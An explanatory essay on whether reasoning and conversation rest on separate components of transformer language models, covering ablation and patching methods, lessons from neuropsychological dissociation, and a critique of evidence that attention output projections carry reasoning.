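# Whether reasoning and conversation sit in separate components of a language model

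## What are the parts of a language model, and what are the two abilities?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. The same program can chat about books and solve competition algebra problems, and researchers have asked whether these two abilities, conversation and reasoning, depend on different parts of it. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, hypothesise that a single kind of weight matrix, the output projection of attention, is mainly responsible for reasoning, while the other matrices keep conversation fluent. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared the mechanisms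 behind grammatical tasks with those behind reasoning and knowledge tasks, and found less clear-cut results. If reasoning did sit in one small part, engineers could train or replace that part without changing the rest of the model.

### Inside one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same internal structure. Shao and Wu ran several of their tests on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. It has 64 layers and about 33 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

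The first step is a lookup. An embedding table gives every token a long list of numbers (a vector), and the model carries one such vector for each position in the text from layer to layer. The technical name for it is the residual stream; "running representation" is plainer. No layer overwrites it. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each part computes something from the running representation and adds the result to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the layer as two additions:

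$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Attention moves information from one position to another. Take the opening "The keys on the cabinet", which a model should continue with "are" and not "is". The last word is singular, so the plural has to come from three words back. For every position the layer multiplies the running representation by three matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the keys at that position and at every earlier one. A function called softmax turns these products into weights that add up to 1, with the largest weight on the best match. The layer averages the values with those weights, and the output projection $W_o$ (o_proj in program code) carries the average back into the running representation. For position $t$:

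$$\mathrm{Attn}(x_t) = W_o \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, W_v x_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{(W_q x_t)\cdot(W_k x_s)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the query vector. If the query at "cabinet" matched the key at "keys", the value from "keys" could pass to "cabinet" the information that "keys" is plural. A layer runs many of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own small query, key and value matrices. The output projection combines their results.

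The MLP part works on each position alone:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big[\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big]$$

The up and gate projections each turn $x$ into a much longer vector. The function $\sigma$ pushes strongly negative numbers close to zero, and $\odot$ multiplies the two long vectors entry by entry, so a gate value near zero switches off the matching entry. The down projection brings the product back to the original length. Many modern models have this gate (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*), though older ones don't. One entry of the long vector is an MLP neuron. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, its column of $W_{\text{down}}$, in proportion to its activation. *Weight Patching* (2026), a method for tracing behaviour back to particular weights, treats both heads and single neurons as units that each add a separate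 term to the running representation.

The formulas leave out normalisation, a rescaling step that keeps the numbers within a steady range as they enter each part of a layer. Barez and colleagues defend the omission by arguing that, for any fixed input, normalisation does little more than multiply everything by one number. But that number depends on the whole sum, so removing one component also changes the scale of all the others. After the last layer, another matrix, called the output head, turns the running representation at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

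These parts differ greatly in size. By Shao and Wu's counts for the 32-billion-parameter model, the embedding table and output head hold 1.5 billion weights, the output projections of all layers together 1.7 billion, the query, key and value projections 2.4 billion, and the MLPs about 27 billion. Placing reasoning in the output projections therefore narrows it to about a twentieth of the network, whereas placing an ability in the MLPs barely narrows its location, because they hold more than four-fifths of the weights.

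According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly routes and combines information, while MLPs mostly transform it and retrieve facts. This division does not obviously match the one between reasoning and conversation, since a chat reply and an algebraic solution both draw on facts and earlier text.

Because the running representation is a sum, a researcher can remove one term and run the rest of the model to see what it loses, which is called ablation. In a hypothetical example from Hanna and colleagues, a model can no longer recall a country's capital after someone sets one neuron's activation to zero. This suggests that the neuron played some role in recalling capitals, but the inference is a little weak because many activations are seldom zero in normal running. Later layers may fail because their input is unlike anything in training, rather than because it lacks the capital. Setting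 the neuron to its average value reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The example also doesn't show that the neuron serves capitals in particular. To show that, a researcher has to check what the model can still do, which is the logic of dissociation.

### How training produces a reasoning model

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. It adjusts all the weights so that the model predicts the next token in ordinary text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which is a good example because its data and intermediate versions are all public. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by another 100 billion with more weight on mathematics, code, and questions with answers. The result is a base model. When given a question, a base model may answer it, or may just as well add more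 questions, as a page of exercises would.

To make a chat model, developers fine-tune the model on examples. It still trains to predict text, but the text is now requests paired with good replies. The reasoning branch of Olmo 3 used about 2.3 million of these examples. Preference tuning then uses pairs of replies, one better than the other, to shift the model towards the better one.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The reward may come from a second model trained to imitate human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced that model with a checking program, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model, the program compares mathematical results with a reference answer and runs code against test cases. This kind of training can produce a reasoning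 model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers.

Fine-tuning on long worked solutions can by itself produce a reasoning model. Many of the small reasoning models whose internals researchers study were made this way, using solutions written by a larger model. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning branch, scored 66.2% on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics exam, after fine-tuning alone, and 78.1% after preference tuning and a long run of reinforcement learning. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on these methods, says that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaches judgement, but that summary is too simple for the present question.

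DeepSeek-AI (2025) took the opposite route in *DeepSeek-R1*, applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model without any example dialogues. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the resulting model, R1-Zero, was poor at conversation. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it did less well at general writing and open questions. The company fixed this by starting over with a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, then adding fine-tuning on other kinds of text and a second round of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero is good evidence that training can improve reasoning without improving conversation by the same amount. It doesn't show where in the network either ability sits, and the base model could already write fluent prose before this training.

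Base, chat and reasoning models do not always come in that order, so a researcher cannot always subtract one from the next. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the chat branch of Olmo 3 began from the fine-tuned weights of the reasoning branch and was then trained on examples without the reasoning steps. Base training can also include material associated with the later stages. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into the last part of base training. In a comparison of two otherwise equal mixes, the one with this material did better on every group of tests, scoring 48.7 against 43.1 in mathematics.

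### What counts as reasoning

In this literature, multi-step reasoning usually means solving mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Studies often use three tests. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from high-school competitions. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is for strong students and has whole-number answers from 0 to 999.

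A problem from AIME 2024 that Shao and Wu use as an illustration shows what "multi-step" involves. Aya walks 9 kilometres and stops for $t$ minutes at a coffee shop. At $s$ kilometres per hour the outing takes 4 hours, and at $s+2$ it takes 2 hours and 24 minutes, with the stop included both times. How long does it take at $s+\tfrac12$? Subtracting the two cases removes the coffee:

$$\frac{9}{s} - \frac{9}{s+2} = 1.6 \;\Rightarrow\; s(s+2) = 11.25 \;\Rightarrow\; s = 2.5$$

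The walk at that speed takes 3.6 hours, so the stop lasts 24 minutes. At 3 kilometres per hour the walk takes 180 minutes, so the answer is 204 minutes. Each step depends on the one before, so a mistake anywhere makes the answer wrong. Shao and Wu print the correct attempt beside a failed one, which also sets up equations and simplifies them in good mathematical English but arrives at 12.

Some of these tests distinguish between models better than others. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model scores 80.6 on GSM8K before any training as a chat or reasoning model, so a model can solve most of that test's problems without such training. On MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500, all the reasoning models in Ettinger and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter comparison score above 92, which leaves little room to tell them apart. AIME spreads models out more, but a year's two papers contain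 only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the score by more than three points. Partly for this reason, Ettinger and colleagues average over 32 runs. A difference of two or three problems on a single run of AIME is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

The three tests also don't measure the ability to plan a journey, weigh a legal argument or guess why a friend is upset. If removing a component ruins AIME scores, that component may serve only algebra, long outputs or careful copying of numbers.

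### What counts as conversation

Conversation has no equally standard test, and the word covers at least three levels of ability. The lowest is writing grammatical sentences, whatever they are about. The next is writing text that fits the context, such as a paragraph about reading when asked for one. The highest is holding a real exchange, which requires the model to work out what the other person wants, keep track of earlier turns and follow instructions, including awkward ones.

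Most studies of where these abilities are located measure only whether the text is grammatical or fits the context. Shao and Wu sort outputs into four levels: nonsense, grammatical but irrelevant, relevant but possibly wrong, and correctly reasoned. They equate conversation with the third level. Their published ablation results come from one request, for a short paragraph on the importance of reading books, although they report similar patterns with other conversations. That request tests whether a model can stay on a familiar topic for a paragraph, but not whether it can remember something from a previous turn or notice that the user is joking.

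The grade matters because the highest one overlaps with reasoning. Hanna and colleagues, following earlier work, call the use of language to do things in the world functional competence. It includes formal reasoning as well as following the state of a discussion and inferring a speaker's intentions. It would be interesting but not very surprising to find that reasoning is separate from the production of grammatical text. A separation between reasoning and the ability to handle an exchange would be a much stronger and stranger result, since a good reply often takes several steps of inference.

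Existing measures of the highest grade each cover only part of it. IFEval and IFBench check whether a reply obeys instructions that a program can verify, while AlpacaEval asks a language model to judge which of two replies is better. Scores on the two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions. During the reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, the IFBench score rose from 34.4 to 68.1 while the AlpacaEval score fell from 78.6 to 69.1, though the AlpacaEval score rose slightly in the 7-billion-parameter version. Training "for reasoning" also often trains part of the ability to converse. The checkable rewards in *Apertus 1.5* cover instructions as well as mathematics, and reinforcement learning with them raised the model's IFEval score from 80.2 to 85.8.

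### What "located in a component" can mean

Shao and Wu make a claim about one kind of matrix, the output projections, in any layer. Others make claims about a range of layers, such as the middle third. Claims about location in this sense are the easiest to test and use, because anyone can find the part without further measurement.

An ability could instead depend on a distinct set of neurons scattered through the whole network. If one neuron in every hundred, in every layer, served only reasoning, and another one in every hundred served only conversation, ablating any whole layer would harm both abilities. A researcher might then conclude that the two were inseparable, even though ablating only the neurons for one ability would leave the other intact.

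Even neurons may be the wrong unit. A single neuron often responds to several concepts that have nothing to do with one another, as Barez and colleagues explain, and many researchers now look for directions of activation, meaning fixed patterns across many numbers at once. One hypothesis is that models hold more concepts than they have dimensions and must therefore let them share, though this remains unproved for large models. Two neurons are enough to show the difference it makes. Let reasoning use the pattern $(1, 1)$ and conversation the pattern $(1, -1)$. Activations of $(3, 1)$ then contain two units of reasoning and one of conversation:

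$$(3,1) = 2\,(1,1) + 1\,(1,-1)$$

Setting the first neuron to zero leaves $(0,1) = \tfrac12(1,1) - \tfrac12(1,-1)$. This damages both abilities, because each uses both neurons. Subtracting the reasoning pattern instead leaves $(1,-1)$, with conversation unchanged. Something similar happens in real models. *Beyond Components* (2025) found several directions within a single attention head, each with its own function.

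A claim of separation may therefore hold for directions but not for neurons, or for neurons but not for layers. Finding a direction also doesn't rule out other representations of the same behaviour. Researchers have identified a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues warn that refusal may have other, unidentified representations across other layers and components.

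## What would show that two abilities rest on separate components?

Researchers who ablate parts of a language model borrow their reasoning from neuropsychologists, who draw conclusions about the healthy mind by studying people with brain injuries. For example, after surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, the patient known as HM could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Another patient, KF, had the opposite problem after a head injury. When given two digits, he could recall only the first, but he scored normally on tests of learning new material.

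HM's case alone is a single dissociation, in which damage harms one ability and spares another. Together with KF's, it makes a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage harms the first ability and spares the second, and another kind does the reverse. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the term to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced it in 1955. In his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, Tim Shallice worked out in detail what each pattern can and cannot establish. When he first heard of KF, he had told a colleague that the case was "theoretically impossible", because in the accepted model every long-term memory passed through the short-term store.

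### The premises

The step from damage to structure rests on several assumptions, and they don't all carry over to language models equally well.

One assumption is that the system has somewhat independent components. Neuropsychologists mostly accept this and study patients to find out which components there are. Researchers can't assume it for reasoning and conversation in a language model, because whether those abilities have separate components is the question in dispute.

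Inferring separate components from the effects of damage also assumes that damage only removes a part and leaves the rest working as before. A language model with frozen weights partly meets this assumption, because it can't relearn anything after an ablation. But later components sometimes compensate for the missing one (self-repair), or fail only because the ablation has given them unusual input.

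Neuropsychologists also have to assume that HM and KF had the same mental architecture before their injuries. Language models are much better subjects in this respect, because a researcher can load the same file twice and damage each copy differently. Researchers have to assume something similar only when they extend the result to other models.

Finally, the tests have to measure the abilities themselves. If an ablated model solves an algebra problem but fails to put the answer where the marking program checks for it, it scores zero even though its reasoning may be fine.

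If reasoning needs component A and conversation doesn't, removing A will harm reasoning alone. A researcher who sees this harm and infers that only reasoning needs A is on safe ground only if nothing else would produce the same harm.

### Why a single dissociation proves little

Something else often would. Suppose that a model gets each step of a calculation right 99% of the time, and that some mild, uniform damage lowers this to 95%. If a problem has $n$ steps and any mistake ruins the answer, the model solves it with probability $p^n$:

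| Steps in the problem | Solved at 99% per step | Solved at 95% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 4 | 96% | 81% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 40 | 67% | 13% |

The same model might also write a chat reply of twenty sentences, with the same chance of a slip in each. The damage raises the average number of slips per reply from 0.2 to one. If readers forgive up to three slips, the share of acceptable replies falls from nearly 100% to 98%. A researcher who tested only 20-step problems and chat would see reasoning get much worse while conversation barely changed, even though the damage was the same everywhere and the model had no separate component for either.

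The arithmetic assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never catches them. Reasoning models sometimes check their work, so accuracy would probably fall more slowly than this. Researchers could still test for uniform damage by varying the length of the problems. If the damage is slight and uniform, the logarithm of accuracy falls in a straight line as steps are added, and accuracy on one-step problems barely changes. If accuracy on one-step problems dropped from 99% to 40% while chat stayed intact, slight damage everywhere could not explain it.

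Shallice called this kind of pattern a resource artefact. His example was a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder, so this difference doesn't show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words.

Practice, like difficulty, affects which abilities survive damage. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained small neural networks on a mix of regular and irregular items, some frequent and some rare. The networks learned the regular and frequent items first, and those items also survived longest when Bullinaria removed connections at random. A language model is trained on far more ordinary prose than competition algebra, so its prose should outlast its algebra under almost any damage. The reverse result, with conversation lost and hard mathematics intact, would be much more surprising and would be stronger evidence of separate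 components.

A single dissociation can still be useful evidence. KF's case alone was enough to refute the theory that all long-term memories pass through the short-term store. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater argues more generally that even one dissociation is a strong constraint if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. A loss of reasoning that spares conversation is a weak constraint because nearly every model can reproduce it.

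### Does a double dissociation settle it?

A double dissociation can rule out a difference in difficulty as the explanation, but only if it meets Shallice's condition that each patient beat the other at one of the two tasks. Two damaged copies of a model would meet this condition if one scored 95 on conversation and 30 on reasoning, and the other scored 40 and 75. They would not meet it if a lightly damaged copy scored 95 and 60 and a heavily damaged copy scored 10 and 30. Each copy would do better at a different ability, but the heavily damaged copy would be worse than the other at both. Damage to a single shared system could produce these scores if conversation was barely affected by light damage and then collapsed suddenly, while reasoning declined steadily.

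Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, argued that even a proper double dissociation need not reveal separate modules. His evidence came from a neural network he had built with Shallice, which learned to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. The network reproduced a puzzling contrast between two patients. One read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

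For every word, a feedforward pathway turned the letters into a first approximation of the meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" connections then refined it. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so the loop was better at correcting a poor first approximation of a concrete word. Removing 20% of the connections leading out of the letter units made the network fail mainly on abstract words, while removing 70% of the connections into the clean-up units made it fail on more of the concrete ones. These opposite patterns appeared even though no part of the network served only one kind of word. Plaut also found that lesions of equal size could have quite different effects depending on which connections were removed, which is a reason to distrust any single striking case.

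Bullinaria replied that the disagreement is largely about the word "module". The two pathways do different work, and the double dissociation correctly distinguished them, but it would be a mistake to label them "abstract words" and "concrete words". This seems right, and it applies directly to language models. Suppose ablating some attention heads ruined algebra, while ablating some MLP neurons ruined small talk. The heads might be copying numbers from one line to the next, and the neurons might be retrieving facts about books and weather. The experiment would show that the two sets of components contribute unequally to the two abilities, but not that one set does the reasoning and the other the talking.

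Network size also affects whether damage produces a double dissociation. In Bullinaria's simulations, apparent double dissociations appeared easily in small networks, where one hidden unit could contribute more to an output than the net total from all the units, because other units cancelled part of its contribution. Such contributions were common with 30 hidden units but rare with 100, and as the networks grew, the double dissociations became single ones. Bullinaria did get a full cross-over from a large, thoroughly mixed network, but only when the irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as the regular ones and the amounts and types of damage were carefully balanced.

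Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow put a number on how often chance alone produces the pattern. As Davies reports, they trained a single network on plurals and past tenses and then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. By their strictest criterion, 126 copies kept their regular verbs and lost the irregular ones, and a single copy did the opposite. The chance that two random lesions form such a pair is therefore

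$$2 \times \frac{126}{13{,}720} \times \frac{1}{13{,}720} \approx 1.3 \text{ in a million.}$$

A double dissociation can turn up by luck if enough lesions are tried. One study found a pair of lesions that showed one among the 13,720 it tested. Someone who ablates thousands of sets of components in a language model and publishes the two best has done much the same, so it matters how many sets were tried.

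Davies concludes that a double dissociation works like any other evidence in science. It cannot prove a theory, but it can shift the odds between a theory with two systems ($T_2$) and a theory with one ($T_1$):

$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

The middle fraction compares how likely the double dissociation $D$ is under each theory. A tiny probability under the one-system theory means little until we compare it with the probability under the two-system theory, which is also small if the damage is random.

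### Damaging a machine that engineers already understand

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on a system whose workings are already understood. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Atari games console. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, but that doesn't make them dedicated to that game. The transistors make up simple circuits, such as ones that add two binary digits, and the games use these circuits in different ways.

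Jonas and Kording concede that the lesions could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game, and that removing larger pieces, such as the graphics chip, might have roughly separated functions. Brains also differ from chips in ways that both weaken and strengthen their argument. A brain has more redundancy, so losing one neuron usually matters less than losing one transistor. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that engineers know a chip has a hierarchy of modules, but nobody knows whether the brain does.

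The choice of tasks probably matters most when testing whether two abilities of a language model rest on separate components. An AIME problem requires reading, copying, arithmetic, planning and formatting all at once. A researcher learns more from small tests that isolate each operation, such as copying a number from an earlier line or adding two digits.

### How to remove a component

"Removing" a component means replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of value matters. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on this kind of research, lists four common choices: zero, the average over many inputs, the original value plus random noise, and the value from a different input.

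A hypothetical neuron usually has an activation of 6 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 4 when it is singular. Setting the activation to zero erases the information about grammatical number, but also puts it four units below the values later layers usually receive. Setting it to its average of 5 is a milder change, but an average can also be a value that never normally occurs, as when another neuron is always at 0 or 10 and averages 5. Adding enough random noise to hide the information may also push the activation out of its usual range.

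Activation patching avoids most of this by using a value the model itself produced. The researcher runs the model on "The key on the cabinet", records the neuron's value, 4, and inserts it while the model reads "The keys on the cabinet". If the model now prefers "is" to "are", the neuron carried the difference between singular and plural. But patching only tests what differs between the two sentences. A matching pair for "reasoning" as a whole is hard to construct, since a request that needs reasoning differs from one that doesn't in many other ways.

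Patching works on activations, but several claims about reasoning concern weights. Hanna and colleagues knew of no equivalent technique for weights when they reviewed these methods in 2025, though *Weight Patching* has since proposed one. Many studies of weights set them to zero, which also risks giving the rest of the model strange input.

Whatever the method, researchers should compare the result with random ablations of the same size. Suppose a researcher removes the 5% of a model's neurons that respond most to mathematics, and accuracy falls by 40 points. If removing a random 5% lowers it by 38 points, the choice of neurons explains almost none of the drop. The random sets should come from the same layers and the same kind of component, since some layers are more fragile than others. Researchers should also test enough random sets to show how much the damage varies.

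Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, ran such a comparison on 17 models, with English and Chinese as the two abilities. In each model, they set the neurons most important to one language to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in each language, relative to random ablations of equal size. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. A full double dissociation therefore held in five of the 17 models, even though English and Chinese seem about as separable as any two abilities.

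The results also depended on how they chose the neurons. They first ranked neurons by an estimate of how much each one affected the model's predictions. In a smaller set of nine models, they also ranked neurons by how much more active each one was for one language. With this second ranking, English passed the test in seven models, and Chinese no longer passed in every model. A neuron can be very active on Chinese text without having much effect on the model's predictions for it.

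Their results also show that a model can pass a standard statistical test with only half of the needed evidence. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English by 8.8 units. Removing the English neurons also seemed to hurt Chinese more, by 4.2, although this figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The test subtracts the second figure from the first, and the model passes because the result, $8.8 - 4.2 = 4.6$, is positive. All 17 models passed, but this shows only that the two sets of neurons differ, not that each language has neurons of its own.

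### Necessary, sufficient, or merely changed

An ablation tests whether a component is necessary, but many components are necessary for reasoning without being specific to it. The output head, for example, is necessary for solving algebra problems because the model can't produce text without it. A researcher might also wrongly dismiss two components that can each do the same job, because removing either one alone does no harm.

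To test whether a component is sufficient for an ability, a researcher either keeps the component and removes the rest of the model, or puts the component into a model that lacks the ability. The search for circuits uses the first method. Patching can use the second on a small scale. The researcher inserts the activation from the plural sentence while the model reads the singular one, and checks whether "are" appears. A positive result shows only that the component is sufficient when combined with the rest of the receiving model. For example, a chat model that can solve equations after a transplant may be relying on arithmetic it could already do.

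A localiser shows less than either test. Brain researchers find areas that process faces by comparing activity when people look at faces with activity when they look at objects, and the same method works on neurons in a language model. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) stresses that the result is a correlation. The neurons it identifies are candidates for ablation.

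Studies of training add another possible confusion, because they often look for the weights that changed most. This is a different matter from where a change would be enough to add an ability, and from where a loss would destroy it. A made-up model with three weights shows how far apart these can be. Let its skill be

$$y = 10a + b + c.$$

Before training, $a = 0.2$, $b = 1$ and $c = 20$, so $y = 23$. Training raises $a$ to 0.3 and $b$ to 1.5 and leaves $c$ unchanged, so $y$ becomes 24.5. The weight $b$ changed most, but the smaller change to $a$ provides two-thirds of the gain. Setting $c$ to zero removes most of the skill, even though training didn't change $c$. A researcher could therefore defend locating the skill in any of the three weights.

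Successfully editing a fact in one layer of a language model doesn't show that the original fact was stored there, because a later layer can override what an earlier one added to the running representation. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used random noise to trace where a model recalls facts, such as which city a landmark is in. They traced recall largely to MLPs in the middle layers, and then changed facts by editing weights there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits in other layers could work just as well, and that the tracing result for a fact was almost useless for predicting which layer would be best to edit.

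The finding concerned facts, not reasoning, and the models were small by present standards. But Wu and colleagues later found a similar gap between locating a component and controlling behaviour through it. They forced on the single neurons that responded most selectively to a concept, such as Paris, which made the text worse without making it about the concept. Adding a direction spread over many neurons did steer the model towards the concept.

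### A checklist for claims of location

A claim that reasoning, or conversation, sits in a particular component should meet these conditions:

1. The researcher chooses the components on one set of problems and tests them on another. In one of Wu and colleagues' models, the measured selectivity of single neurons fell from about 6 to about 2 on fresh examples.
2. The ablation does clearly more harm than many random ablations of equal size, in the same layers and the same kind of component.
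3. The effect survives a gentler replacement than zero, such as an average or a patched value.
4. The tests include short reasoning problems and demanding conversations, at several strengths of damage, so that difficulty alone can't explain the result.
5. A different ablation produces the opposite pattern, with a true cross-over in the scores.
6. There is separate evidence of sufficiency, if the claim is that the component produces the ability and isn't just needed for it.
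7. The result holds under another way of ranking the components, and in models from more than one family.

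## Is reasoning located in the output projection of attention?

In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Shao and Wu hypothesise that the output projection is "the single or at least the most important module" for reasoning. They are less confident that the other parts handle conversation. Their evidence comes from four tests: comparing weights before and after training for reasoning, swapping parts between two models, training only chosen parts, and destroying one kind of part at a time. The first three concern reasoning, and the last concerns conversation. None of them measures both abilities after the same intervention, so they cannot establish even a single dissociation.

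### Which weights change most

DeepSeek made a series of small reasoning models by fine-tuning open models on text from R1, its large reasoning model. Each of these distilled models has the same structure as the model it started from, so Shao and Wu could subtract one set of weights from the other. For each matrix in each layer, they computed the size of the change:

$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(W^{\text{reasoning}}_{ij} - W^{\text{base}}_{ij}\right)^2}$$

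In the Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the output projection changed at least twice as much as any other kind of matrix. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it changed the most of the attention matrices but second most overall. It changed the most overall in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and in two Llama models from Meta, with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

The result at 32 billion parameters is stronger than it looks, because this measure adds up changes over all the entries of a matrix and so tends to be higher for larger matrices. Each MLP matrix has about five times as many entries as an output projection. If the total change in the output projection is still twice as large, its typical weight moved more than four times as far as a typical MLP weight ($2 \times \sqrt{5} \approx 4.5$).

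Shao and Wu also divided each weight's change by its original value. These ratios form two peaks for the output projection but a single peak around zero for every other kind of matrix. They take this as a further sign that the output projection has a distinct role. But they clipped the ratios to the range from −1 to 1 before plotting them. If many ratios lay outside that range, clipping would pile them up at the two ends, which could by itself produce two peaks. Peaks well inside the range would need another explanation, and the paper doesn't propose one.

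The output projection does seem to change unusually much in these models, but it is harder to say what the change is for. Fine-tuning on R1's text teaches a model to write very long answers, to hesitate and double-check, and to follow a new format, as well as whatever it teaches about solving problems. The subtraction does not separate these effects. A large change can also matter less than a small one, as in the earlier example with three weights. And all six reasoning models learned from the same teacher, so the agreement between the six pairs is weaker evidence than six independent training efforts would be. Shao and Wu acknowledge at this point that the pattern might be a coincidence, which is why they went on to intervene in the models.

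### Swapping parts between two models

For the second test, Shao and Wu took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model specialised for mathematics, and replaced one type of component in every layer with the same component from its distilled counterpart. They did no further training and tested each model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

| Model | Problems solved | Average length of answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
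| Base model | 2 | 2,421 |
| Base model with new output projections | 6 | 5,418 |
| Base model with new query, key and value projections | 0 | 2,058 |
| Base model with new MLPs | 0 | 15,532 |
| Distilled reasoning model | 7 | 11,892 |

The model with new output projections correctly calculated that Aya's walk takes 204 minutes, although the researchers had expected any such mixture of old and new components to write nonsense or irrelevant text. With new query, key and value projections, the model wrote readable mathematics but gave the wrong answer, 12. With new MLPs, it repeated phrases about walking speeds.

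This is the paper's most striking result, but it rests on very few problems. In the best case, where the six solved problems include the original two, the swap changed the outcome on four problems, all for the better. If the swap had no effect and each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Repeating the test over many runs, or using the 500 problems of MATH-500, would have shown much more clearly whether the gain was real.

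The two failed swaps are also poor evidence about where reasoning is. Both parent models write fluent text, so each model's MLPs work well enough with the parts they were trained with. The nonsense must come from a mismatch between parts. The model with new MLPs could equally be described as the reasoning model with old attention, old embeddings and old normalisation. Someone starting from that description might conclude that fluency sits in attention, the opposite of what Shao and Wu believe.

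According to the appendix, the mixed models often gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers through the software's chat interface, so the researchers used an interface that simply continues text. They suspect that the chat interface mishandled the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation). The base model also had no proper training for chat, so the new output projections may not have caused the bad answers. Still, the swap gives no evidence that a model can hold a conversation after its output projections are changed.

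At 7 billion parameters the gain disappeared. New output projections did no harm, but they made the answers longer without making them more accurate. Shao and Wu suspected a mismatch in the normalisation weights, which differ more between the two models at this size, but the model still failed to reason after they copied those weights too. They then suggested that the new normalisation weights didn't suit the remaining old parts. This could be true, but the hypothesis still failed at 7 billion parameters, as did the first attempt to rescue it.

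Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, ran a version of the experiment more favourable to this hypothesis on the same pair of 7-billion-parameter models. They replaced only the distilled model's MLPs with the old ones. This hybrid kept the reasoning model's output projections, all its other attention weights, its embeddings and its normalisation. If reasoning were mainly in the output projections, the hybrid should have reasoned fairly well. It averaged 29.4% over four tests of mathematics and science, with answers of about 1,200 tokens. Retraining the normalisation weights to fit the hybrid raised the average only to 29.9%. A 32-billion-parameter hybrid built from a different reasoning model, QwQ-32B, also showed little sign of reasoning.

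They then added a small network beside each old MLP and trained it to imitate what fine-tuning had changed in that MLP. With these networks, the 7-billion-parameter hybrid scored 55.2% and its answers grew to about 7,200 tokens. The changes in the MLPs therefore matter a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that MLPs are for conversation rather than reasoning.

However, the hybrid's low score understates how much the other parts contribute. Almost a third of its answers broke down into repetition, compared with 0.2% for the intact reasoning model, so mismatch also lowered the score. Each added network consists of thousands of features, or units that switch on for particular inputs. Of the 229,000 features in total, 811 respond almost only to the formatting of the prompt. Adding just those 811 raised the average from 29.4% to 46.5%, about two-thirds of the full gain, while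 the answers stayed short at about 1,500 tokens. Much of the hybrid's trouble apparently came from handling the prompt, and once it could do that, the new attention weights and the old MLPs together solved a fair number of problems.

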